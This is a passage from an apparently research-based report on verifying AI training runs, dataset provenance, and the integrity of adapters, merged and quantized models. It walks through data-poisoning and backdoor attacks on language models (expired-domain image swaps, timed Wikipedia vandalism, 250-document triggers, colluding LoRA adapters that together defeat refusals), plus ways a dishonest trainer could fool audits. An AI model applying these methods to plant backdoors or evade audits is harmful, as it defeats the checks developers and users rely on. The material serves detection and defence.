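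This check is weak because the verifier has to tolerate small rounding differences between honest runs, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. For example, someone who has stolen a finished model could invent a series of earlier checkpoints leading up to it, then adjust the supposed training examples until each invented step falls within the tolerance. The record would look like a real training history. A stricter tolerance would make this harder but could reject honest trainers who used different hardware.

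Proof-of-training-data, a method from Dami Choi and colleagues, checks a model's checkpoints for traces of the training data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) explains that language models temporarily do unusually well on examples they have just trained on. A verifier can therefore recover a rough order of the data by testing whether each checkpoint does better on the batch it supposedly just trained on.

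This method works well against a trainer who invents the whole dataset, but less well against one who also trains on undeclared examples. If the declared examples were really used, they leave the expected traces even when the trainer has added a few others. Donaghy and colleagues make a similar criticism of both methods, since an attacker may need only a few examples to plant a backdoor.

### Optimistic and zero-knowledge verification

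Optimistic verifiable training, which Megha Srivastava and colleagues proposed in 2024, handles rounding differences by having the trainer calculate with extra precision, round the intermediate results, and record which way it rounded. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to a whole number would give 2 and 3. An auditor who follows the trainer's recorded choice gets the same answer as the trainer. Badash and colleagues say that this method requires the trainer to store a lot of data.

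The method is "optimistic" because users accept the result unless an auditor disputes it. If the auditor repeats the run and gets a different final hash, the two sides can compare hashes at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half where they first diverge, and so on. For a run of 100,000 steps, finding the first disputed step takes about 17 comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only that step. However, an auditor still has to repeat the whole run to find out whether the final hashes differ.

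A zero-knowledge proof lets others check a training run without repeating it. The trainer produces a mathematical proof that each update followed the declared rules, and anyone can check it quickly without seeing the data or the weights. This would be ideal for a company that wants to keep its methods secret. However, Liu and Sharma consider such proofs usually too slow to be practical. They cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, which is about 160 times smaller than Open-1B.

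### Fingerprints and selective replay

Liu and Sharma's method combines fast fingerprints with occasional replays. To get the fingerprint, the program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table after every update and hashes the result. Changing only a few weights would almost certainly alter the fingerprint. To keep it the same, an attacker must change many weights at once, which makes the cheating easier to notice when a replay covers that step.

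The method was tested on models with up to 2 billion weights. At the largest size, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The record also lets a verifier check whether a particular example was in the training data, which could reveal a developer who trained on the test questions.

In the fast version, users have to trust an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate or modify it without spoiling the record. Attackers have often reverse-engineered such programs, so the program is a weaker basis for trust than steps anyone can repeat.

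*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies selective replay to a smaller job, fine-tuning that a customer pays another company to do. The tests covered models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights and included deliberate attacks. Fine-tuning is short enough to make replay practical. But the auditor needs a compatible GPU and software, and sees the checkpoints, training states and batches for the replayed steps. A customer with confidential data may not want an auditor to see it, and hiding it would require further proofs.

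### How many steps an auditor has to check

Suppose a run has N steps and a dishonest trainer altered m of them. An auditor who picks k steps at random and repeats them exactly will find at least one altered step with a probability of about

1 − (1 − m/N)^k

The fraction m/N is the chance that a single check finds an altered step, so (1 − m/N)^k is the chance that all k checks miss. For a run of 100,000 steps with 3,000 checks:

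| Altered steps | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% |

An auditor can catch widespread cheating by repeating only 3% of the run, but will probably miss a single altered step. A 95% chance of finding that step would require checking 95,000 different steps, which is nearly the whole run.

An attacker may need only one training step. A typical step of Open-1B processed 4.7 million tokens, enough to fit several hundred poisoned documents. The trainer could also ignore the data and replace the weights directly. A large change in the weights would be suspicious, so auditors should also check the steps where the weights changed most, along with the last few steps before release.

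The percentages above assume that the trainer publishes the hashes before learning which steps the auditor will choose. Otherwise, it could alter only the steps that won't be checked. The hashes must also show that each step began with exactly the weights that the previous step produced, or the trainer could change the model between steps and every replay would still succeed. Finally, the steps must be chosen at random, so the percentages wouldn't apply if volunteers picked whichever steps were easiest to check.

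### What still prevents independent checks

The numerical obstacles look solvable. Developers can keep the order of addition, the random numbers and the order of the data the same in each run, or use exact sums where the number format allows it. Nobody seems to have repeated a very large training run bit for bit on a different vendor's hardware, but the experiments so far give no reason to think it is impossible.

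Cost is harder to overcome than irreproducible arithmetic. Even if reproducible arithmetic needed no extra computing, repeating a run would take as much computing as the original. A volunteer can rebuild many Debian packages on an ordinary computer, whereas repeating the training of Open-1B, a small model, at its original speed would occupy 48 expensive GPUs for four weeks. Random checks reduce the cost considerably, but they may miss very limited tampering. Cheaper hardware will make today's models easier to check, although developers will probably use it to train larger ones.

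Auditors can't even try to repeat the training of most published models, because the publishers haven't released what they would need. DeepSeek's engineers may be able to repeat their own training steps exactly, but outsiders can't without the data, the intermediate checkpoints and the full training code. Publishers could release these without any new technology, but they often have commercial or legal reasons not to. A company that trained on private messages, for example, would have good reason to withhold the data.

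A perfect repeat of a training run, like an attestation, can't show that the data was safe. Open-1B's training data contains 332 million documents from four public collections. The team relied mainly on filtering that the collections' makers had already done and added only three simple filters. A replay would include any poisoned pages in those collections and still give the right hash, so someone would still have to find out where the documents came from and who could have changed them.

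## Why a dataset's origin is hard to establish

Most of the material in large training datasets comes from the public web, where people published it for other purposes and almost nobody signed it. Several organizations and programs process this material before a developer downloads the finished dataset, and each usually discards information that would help trace the material to its source.

### From a web page to a training example

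Many datasets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages collected by a crawler, which is a program that copies pages automatically. The crawler saves each page's text with its address and the date. For a blog post about repairing bicycle brakes, the archive shows what the address returned that day, but not who wrote the post, whether the blogger had copied it from a manual, or whether someone had broken into the site and changed it.

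A filtering program then keeps or discards the post based on its quality. Small changes in the program's settings can affect millions of examples. LAION, the non-profit that made LAION-5B, later released two cleaned versions of it. Both relied on a classifier that scored how likely each image was to be unsafe, from 0 to 1. LAION (2024) reports that one version left out 65 million pairs that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in the caption. The other used a threshold of 0.45 and left out 176 million. To reconstruct either version, someone would need to know the threshold and have the right version of the classifier, which is itself a trained model.

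The next program removes duplicates. If 40 websites have copied the brake post, it keeps one copy, which may not be the original. It discards the other 39 pages and their addresses, which removes the evidence that anyone copied the text and may remove the only page that named its author.

Some datasets also need labels, such as a rating of how helpful an answer is. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that labels depend on which version of the instructions the labelers followed, who the labelers were, and how they settled disagreements. A file with only the final labels doesn't record any of this.

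Finally, developers mix the web text with code, books and other sources, and pack everything into large files. Unless they keep the addresses with the text, someone who finds the brake post in these files can't tell which source it came from.

The sources can also change without warning. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a crawling service that changes how it removes duplicates. Even a change in how often a program retries failed downloads can alter the dataset's contents.

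Developers could avoid most of these losses by keeping web addresses, filter settings and a list of discarded duplicates. This would take some storage and effort but no new technology. Even with these records, they couldn't recover an author's identity if it wasn't on the web page.

### Datasets stored as links

Publishing a dataset as links to images saves space, since the images LAION-5B links to would take up several hundred terabytes. Privacy and copyright are other common reasons. But the images can change after someone compiles the list and before a user downloads them.

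Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and a new owner can put different images at the old addresses. The researchers estimated that controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of this kind, would have cost $60. They also calculated what $1,000 would have bought in each dataset. The last two columns below are minimums.

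| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en (English part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired.

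An attacker may not need more than these tiny shares. In a simulation on their own computers, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the altered data. The model misclassified a chosen image in the intended way 60% of the time.

The researchers bought some of the expired domains to see whether people still downloaded the datasets, and returned an error to every request. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had done this. The one suspicious domain in Conceptual Captions 3M belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

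Innocent changes were far more common than attacks. About nine months after LAION-400M's release, 183 million of its 408 million images differed noticeably from the originals. Two laboratories that trained on "LAION-400M" in different years therefore used rather different data, even if nobody attacked either one.

The prices and percentages are for 2022 and 2023. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION's, have since begun to publish a hash of each image, and the researchers gave img2dataset, the most popular download tool, an option to check these hashes. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

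A user who accepted only exact hash matches would also lose two-thirds of Conceptual Captions 3M. Of the 3.3 million images the dataset listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Many websites had probably just resized or recompressed their pictures. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, would keep more of the dataset, but attackers can design images to fool them.

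### Datasets stored as content

Storing the content itself prevents later changes, but it can also permanently preserve tampering that was present when the content was copied. Wikipedia, for example, publishes regular copies of all its articles, and many language datasets use them. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within hours, but if a copy is made before they do, the vandalized text stays in that copy, and the hash will match for every user.

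Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have put malicious text into 6.5% of the articles in an English copy of Wikipedia. They made no edits, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure. They recommended that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or wait a day and include any corrections before publishing. For the archive as a whole, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

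Common Crawl is harder to protect in this way, since it has no editors and no agreed correct version of each page.

### Licences and datasets made from other datasets

Many datasets contain little or no newly collected material. Their makers combine existing datasets, select from them, or have a model generate examples. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) covers 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets on Hugging Face. It describes relationships that can branch and even form loops, because one model's output can become training data for its successors. Publishers record these relationships mostly by hand. Earlier research cited in the paper found that most models and datasets on Hugging Face had no documentation.

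Licence restrictions can be lost when datasets are combined. Suppose a dataset's licence allows only non-commercial use. Somebody combines the dataset with four others and uploads the result under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. A company that checks the licence will conclude that it may sell a product trained on the data. The uploader had no right to grant that permission, although every file is intact and the uploader may have acted in good faith.

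The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace datasets back to their original creators, has found missing and incorrect licence labels in its audits of popular datasets. Incorrect labels are more dangerous, because a careful company would investigate a missing label but may see no reason to question one that is present.

Model-generated examples make a dataset's origin even harder to establish. Some model licences forbid using the output to train a competing model, so a developer needs to know which model produced the text, but normally can't tell from the text itself. Developers may also have model-generated text in their datasets without knowing it, because so much of it is now on the web.

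### LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). He compared the images with databases of known abuse material, searched for similar images and used classifiers. Outside organizations then checked the matches and validated 1,008 instances among about 5.8 billion links.

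LAION had filtered the dataset before publishing it, but the filters missed these images. It withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, when many people already had copies. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop its distribution, when no central authority hosts it. If LAION had hosted the images itself, they would have been easier to delete, but LAION would have been distributing them.

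LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had computed hashes of the images in early 2023 because of the poisoning study by Carlini and colleagues. For the cleanup, it compared these hashes with lists from child-protection organizations and from Thiel, so nobody at LAION had to open an image. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008. LAION considers 2,236 an upper limit on links to known material, since many of them were probably already dead.

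Hashes were useful here only because other people had already found and catalogued the images, so the dataset could still contain material that nobody had reported by July 2024. LAION concluded that automatic filters alone were not reliable enough.

LAION also said owners of other copies could clean them by deleting every link that isn't in the new list. The deleted links include millions of harmless ones, so comparing the lists doesn't reveal which links lead to abuse material. Owners can do this only if they know their data came from LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely downloaded the largest LAION collections in full and instead used smaller selections, some with different names. The Public Multimodal Dataset, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en.

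Nobody has a complete list of the models trained on LAION-5B, because developers didn't have to register to download it and don't have to state what they trained on. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a "long tail" of image generators derived from it that nobody could count. Removing a link from the dataset has no effect on a model that has already trained on the image, so Thiel called for developers to withdraw the affected models too. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway ML did not remove an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had trained on LAION data, until August 2024, eight months after the report. Stanford had identified that version as the most popular model for generating explicit images.

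### A few hundred documents among millions

Inspecting a dataset's contents may not make up for not knowing where it came from. Inspecting a large dataset means checking a sample, which works well if a problem is widespread, but a study of poisoned training data suggests that serious problems can be extremely rare within a dataset.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers repeated each set-up three times and trained 72 models in all.

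In this study, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, though 100 were not. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, but 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The same pattern appeared when the study's researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

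A poisoned document in the main experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If ordinary documents were about as long, the largest model's dataset held roughly 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 was poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. They would have to read about 430,000 for an even chance, which would take more than three years of full-time work at a minute per document.

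An automatic filter might well have caught these particular documents, since they contained gibberish. The study's limits also make the threat less certain. The largest model was small by current standards, and producing gibberish does little harm. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

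The percentage of a dataset that comes from reputable sources is a poor measure of its safety. A record of origins would let an investigator look for patterns that are invisible in the text, such as 250 unrelated documents all coming from websites that changed hands in the same month. The record would not expose an attacker who used long-established websites.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

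The poisoned documents were visibly strange, but in another series of experiments, people who read the training data found nothing wrong with it.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls. This "teacher" then generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that contained anything else. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model, the "student", on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answered "owl" far more often than before.

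Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the published version of the study, reports that in tests with GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. A teacher that gave harmful answers also passed on this tendency through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Code and written-out mathematical reasoning also transmitted traits.

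The researchers read many examples and asked other models to classify them, but neither method reliably detected the traits in the data. The patterns seem to pass on a trait only between models with the same starting weights, since a student based on a different model usually didn't acquire it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI had developed both from the same checkpoint.

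Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. In simplified form, suppose that the teacher's training changed the original weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, its output then differs from the original model's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student starts from the original weights and takes one small training step to imitate that output, with the error measured as a squared difference, the step is

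s = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change shows whether the two point in similar directions:

Δ · s = η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. A student that started from different weights would have a different J, and the result would no longer be a square. The theorem covers a single small step, so it shows why traits can pass through unrelated data but not how strongly they will pass in a full training run.

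### How robust the effect is

Later experiments found that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model that loved wolves, using LoRA adapters of different ranks. Without fine-tuning, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. This rose to 50.4% at rank 32 but to 22.0% at rank 256, and ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights produced no effect. The rank-32 figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard instructions that had accompanied every training example.

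The paper's title is probably too strong. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't examine the models in which the effect had been most reliable. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a simple network that recognizes handwritten digits, and their theorem doesn't depend on LoRA.

When the effect occurs, it can persist across generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built chains in which each model trained on numbers generated by the one before. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untreated model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so these rates may not be typical.

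Without the standard instructions, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed traces of the trait. A developer who tested only the answers would have concluded that the trait was gone.

Numbers are an artificial example because few developers fine-tune a model on them. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), a study of faithful paraphrases, traits also passed through reworded text. Two of five animal preferences transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all. No human checked that the paraphrases were neutral, so some hints may have remained in the wording. Vo and colleagues also cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary language transmitted a trait between models of different designs. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the route in that work as data selection, the choice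 of which examples to include. If this holds up, developers would need to know which model filtered their data as well as which model wrote it.

Most of these experiments involve simple preferences, and it isn't clear how often anything similar happens in commercial training. But they show that a developer can't certify model-generated data by reading it. Recording which model generated each example, and which base model it came from, would take little effort and would identify the cases where the risk is greatest. The abstract of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in Nature, also suggests that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and training data.

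### Hashes, versions and signed manifests

The easiest improvement is to publish a hash of every item. Hashes let users detect changes and, as LAION showed, let a publisher remove known harmful material without looking at it. They have to cover the images or documents themselves, but LAION-5B originally came with hashes of only the web addresses and captions.

LAION used MD5 for its checks, but researchers can create two different files with the same MD5 hash. An attacker who had prepared such a pair in advance could swap one file for the other unnoticed, so SHA-256 is a better choice for new datasets.

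Versioning tools such as DVC and lakeFS do for datasets roughly what Git does for source code. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that each saved version is a fixed reference, so developers can identify the exact data a training run used while other people continue to update the collection. If the dataset is a list of links, however, the tool preserves only the links. The history also begins only when somebody adds the data to the tool, which may be long after the crawl.

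Keeping permanent versions of a dataset can conflict with the need to delete content from it. During LAION's revision, Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to images that might contain private information about children, and LAION removed every link that matched. An organization can delete such content from its old versions and keep only the hashes. It can still recognize the images if they reappear, but nobody can repeat the original training run exactly.

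Croissant, a format developed through the industry group MLCommons, addresses scattered documentation by describing a dataset's files, fields, source and licence in a standard way that programs can read. This would make a chain of datasets much easier to follow automatically. But the descriptions are only as accurate as what publishers enter, and a program that copies an incorrect licence from one dataset to the next will spread the mistake faster than people did.

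A signed manifest could combine these pieces. For the brake post, it might list the post's address, the crawl date, the text's hash, and the filters the post passed. One signature would cover the entries for the whole dataset. As with a signed model, the signature would show who vouches for the list, but not whether the post was accurate or whether someone had tampered with it before the crawl.

The manifest could also name the model and version that produced any generated data, and a combined dataset's manifest could point to those of its sources. Developers could then include the manifest's hash in the signed record of a training run. An investigator who found a harmful image could use these records to search for the datasets that contained it and then for the models trained on them, which was impossible with LAION-5B.

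Publishers can do all of this with existing tools when they build a new dataset, but for older datasets, much of the information no longer exists. The search would also miss any model whose developer kept its training data secret, unless the law required disclosure.

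## Adapters, merged models and quantized copies

Many files on model hubs are derived from models that someone else published. The original model may be signed and well documented, but that helps users of a derived file only if they can confirm that the file came from that exact model. Derived files often come with little more than the original model's name, even though their origin should be one of the easier things to check, since making an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy takes far less computing than training a large model from scratch.

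### How an adapter identifies its base model

LoRA adapters take little compute to make and are easy to share. At rank 16, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the matrix. In an example from Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the manual for a library that trains adapters, the adapter for a model with 350 million weights consists of a 6.3 MB weights file and a small configuration file.

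The configuration file is where the base model's name appears. An example in Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, for an adapter to the language model BERT, includes these two entries:

`"base_model_name_or_path": "bert-base-uncased"`

`"revision": null`

The first is a name that the base model's publisher can point at new weights. The second could fix a version, but it is empty in the example. According to Hugging Face's *Models*, another page of the manual, the base model's main version loads if the adapter's publisher didn't set a revision. A user who has pinned the adapter to one commit can therefore still get different base weights next month.

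A developer who loads an adapter can use its base model without typing the model's name or even thinking about it. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a loading function that finds the base model's name in the adapter's configuration, loads that model and applies the adapter to it.

The format also allows vaguer records, since the configuration only has to give the adapter's type and the matrices it changes. Hugging Face recommends adding the base model's name but doesn't require it. The name can also be a path to a folder on the publisher's computer, which is useless to anyone else. None of the example configurations contains a hash of the base weights.

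Even an exact commit of the base model may not identify the weights that the adapter's maker used. QLoRA, a popular way to save memory, trains an adapter on top of a quantized base model. Someone who later adds that adapter to the full-precision weights gets a slightly different model from the one its maker tested. The library notes the quantization in the model card, but the adapter loads without the card. Other methods, such as PiSSA, alter the base weights before training. The library can convert the finished adapter to work with the original base, but only if the publisher kept a copy of the adapter from before training.

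### Missing records

Researchers have measured how often some records are missing, though not records of base versions. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that publishers had left more than half of the licence and reuse-method fields empty. The reuse method is what the publisher did to the parent model, such as fine-tuning, merging or quantizing it. Without this record, users may know the parent but not how the new file was made from it.

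The researchers trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags. With these predictions, they could trace 131,788 chains from parent to descendant, up from 31,795. Such predictions could help an investigator decide where to look, but they are a poor substitute for a publisher's record because some will be wrong and none identifies a particular version of the parent.

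Nobody seems to have counted how many adapters leave the base model's revision blank. Since the library doesn't prompt for one, most publishers probably don't provide it. Ordinary fine-tuned models have a similar problem. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce a chatbot's configuration file, which names the model's apparent parent, microsoft/DialoGPT-small, but gives no commit or hash.

### What happens when the base model changes

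Suppose a weight in the base model is 0.50 when someone trains an adapter, and the adapter adds 0.20, so the adapted model uses 0.70. The publisher then retrains the base model, and the weight becomes 0.62. With the same adapter, the adapted model now uses 0.82, a value nobody trained or tested. When millions of weights shift like this, the adapted model might behave almost as before or much worse.

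The software loads the adapter without an error because the matrices still have the right shape. If the publisher had changed their shape, loading would fail, which would be better for the user. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the link between adapter and base as a dependency that no resolver enforces. A resolver is the part of a package installer that picks compatible versions. A Python package can declare that it needs version 2.3 of a library, and the installer will refuse version 3.0. An adapter's publisher can describe the right version of the base model in the model card, but a program that loads the adapter won't check it.

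An adapter's record of its base model would be easy to improve. The training library could automatically write the base model's commit and a hash of its weights into the adapter's configuration, and the loading library could check that hash against the loaded base model before applying the adapter. If the publisher also signed the whole adapter folder, the signature would cover this record.

A signed record would still be only the publisher's claim about which base they used. A user can roughly test the claim by loading the adapter onto the named base and checking that it performs as advertised. A stricter test is to repeat the fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than the original training but requires the fine-tuning data.

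### An adapter compared with a code patch

An adapter resembles a patch, the traditional way to share a change to source code. A patch lists the lines to remove and add, so a reviewer can study the change without rereading the whole program. An adapter also isolates a change. A user can see which matrices it alters and by how much, and can switch it off to get the original model back.

However, an adapter contains nothing comparable to the information that ties a patch to its original. A patch usually includes a few unchanged lines around each edit, and Git adds shortened hashes of the old and new files. If the surrounding lines no longer match, the patching tool normally won't apply the change.

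A more serious difference is that a reviewer can't read an adapter the way they can read a patch. If a patch added a line that accepted the password "letmein" for every account, most programmers would object at once. An adapter can contain an equally simple hidden rule, but training spreads it over thousands of numbers that mean nothing individually. A reviewer also can't remove the bad parts and keep the good ones, as the XZ maintainer could with his colleague's commits, because an adapter's training examples all contribute to the same numbers.

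Two adapter files with different hashes can make the same change to a model. For example, doubling every number in matrix B and halving every number in matrix A changes the file's hash but not the product BA, so the adapter has the same effect. A hash can identify an adapter file, but to compare what two adapters do to the base weights, a reviewer has to multiply out BA for each.

### Screening adapters for backdoors

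Attackers can put a backdoor in an adapter by poisoning its training data. A hub can look for strange behaviour by running the adapted model on test prompts, but *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) explains that this depends on choosing prompts close to the trigger, which the hub doesn't know. Running thousands of adapters on many prompts is also slow. Researchers have therefore tried to find backdoors by calculating statistics from the weights alone.

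Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, break the change BA into simple components and measure the size of each. These sizes, σ₁ to σᵣ, are called singular values. One of their statistics is the largest component's share of the total:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + ... + σᵣ)

E is 0.8 for an adapter with three components of sizes 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 for one with sizes 4, 3 and 3. A backdoor is often one simple rule that links a trigger to a response, so the researchers expected it to concentrate the change in fewer components. They calculated five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer of the model, then trained a classifier on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters.

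The classifier made no mistakes on a further 50 harmless and 50 backdoored adapters. Separate classifiers for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models got the same result. This is encouraging because the method doesn't need the trigger or the training data and is fast enough to screen a whole hub.

The test was fairly easy, though. It included only two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the researchers made the test adapters the same way as the ones used to train the classifier. They also assumed that the attacker wasn't trying to evade detection. Even with no false alarms among 50 harmless adapters, the true false-alarm rate for one model family could be as high as about 6%, which would mean up to about 600 false alarms on a hub with 10,000 harmless adapters.

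*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also reports perfect separation, for adapters to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Its detector uses the overall size of the change across 196 matrices. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found overall size to be the weakest of their five statistics for all three model families. The findings may conflict because the two studies measured different layers, or because each detector was fitted to the way its researchers trained their backdoors. Neither study shows how well these methods would work against a real attacker, who could train an adapter to keep the statistics normal.

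Screening may be more reliable when a hub is looking for a known kind of content. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) studies adapters that make image generators produce child sexual abuse material. It finds that the largest components of the change an adapter makes to a model's weights reveal the subject of its training images. A moderator can therefore check an adapter without generating pictures, and developers can train the detector on substitute examples, so nobody has to handle illegal material. The signal survived added noise, rescaling and lower numerical precision. The paper proposes the method as one layer of moderation, alongside checks of metadata and image hashes. It could be especially useful for adapters that circulate outside a hub, where there is no metadata to check.

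### Adapters that are harmful only together

Users can load several adapters at once, so screening each one separately may not be enough. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) trained pairs of adapters, one to imitate Shakespeare's style and the other to solve maths problems, that passed ordinary tests individually. The model refused harmful requests about as often with either adapter alone as it did with none, but with both loaded it answered most of them, even without special wording.

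Ding used two automatic judges to decide whether an answer was harmful. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered in AdvBench, one of two test collections:

| Model | Either adapter alone | Both, by Llama Guard 3 | Both, by HarmBench's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0% | 98.2% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0% | 100% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0% | 98.2% | 83.9% |

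These rates are probably a little high as a general guide, because Ding trained the adapters on other requests from the same collection. The effect was weaker but still large on the second collection, HarmBench, where HarmBench's own classifier gave rates of 47.8% to 68.6% with both adapters and 0.9% to 10.5% with only one.

The effect also depended on which adapters were combined. When Ding combined each adapter with an unrelated one for coding, the model answered no more harmful requests than expected from the coding adapter alone. A screening method that compares an adapter's weights with a known "safety direction" didn't clearly distinguish the colluding adapters from harmless ones.

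A hub with 10,000 adapters would have to test about 50 million pairs, or 167 billion groups of three. Ding concludes that testing every combination is infeasible. That is clearly true for larger groups, although a large company might be able to test all the pairs for one popular base model.

A company can protect its own service by testing only the few adapters it plans to run together, recording the hashes of the adapters and the base model, and repeating the test whenever one of them changes. Hubs could also test the combinations that publishers recommend. An attacker would probably have to recommend a combination, because few users would happen to choose the two adapters the attack needs.

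### What merging removes

A publisher can also merge an adapter into its base model and distribute the result as one file. Each affected weight is then the sum of its original value and the adapter's change. Hugging Face warns that users can't unmerge the weights or switch the adapter off afterwards.

Someone who has the exact base model can still subtract it from the merged model and recover much of the change, though rounding may have erased small parts of it. If the publisher merged two adapters, subtraction gives only their total. A total change of 0.3 to some weight could be 0.1 from one adapter and 0.2 from the other, or 0.5 and −0.2. The merged file doesn't record the split, so a user who finds a problem can't tell which adapter caused it.

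Publishers also merge whole models. A simple method takes a weighted average:

W = 0.6 W₁ + 0.4 W₂

A user who has only the merged weights can't recover either parent model. OWASP warns that attackers can exploit merging to bypass reviews, and notes that merged models have topped a public leaderboard. If one of several parents is harmful, the merged model may inherit some of that parent's behaviour while its page advertises the others.

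A merge is much easier to repeat than a training run, however, because it is fixed arithmetic on existing files and requires no training data. To repeat the weighted average above, a checker would need both parents' hashes, the values 0.6 and 0.4, the number format and the version of the merging software. Some other methods randomly discard part of each parent's changes, so the checker would also need the random seed. The publisher may have tried hundreds of ratios before choosing 0.6, but the checker only has to repeat the final calculation.

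If the hashes match, the merged model contains nothing beyond its declared parents. If they don't, the publisher may have added something or the checker may have missed a setting. The check also requires the parents to remain available, which is a weakness because owners can delete their repositories.

An SLSA record can list any number of inputs, and two of them could be the parents of a merged model. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore seem to go too far when they argue that existing attestation formats such as SLSA can't represent the ancestry of AI models, which often have several parents from different organizations. Liu and Tsai think the format has room for the necessary information about quantization but needs rules that make publishers provide it.

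### Why signing a quantized copy doesn't tie it to the original

People who run models on their own computers typically use quantized copies, often made by someone other than the original publisher. If a lab signs its full-precision model and a volunteer makes a four-bit copy for laptops, the lab's signature can't verify the copy, because quantization changes the bytes.

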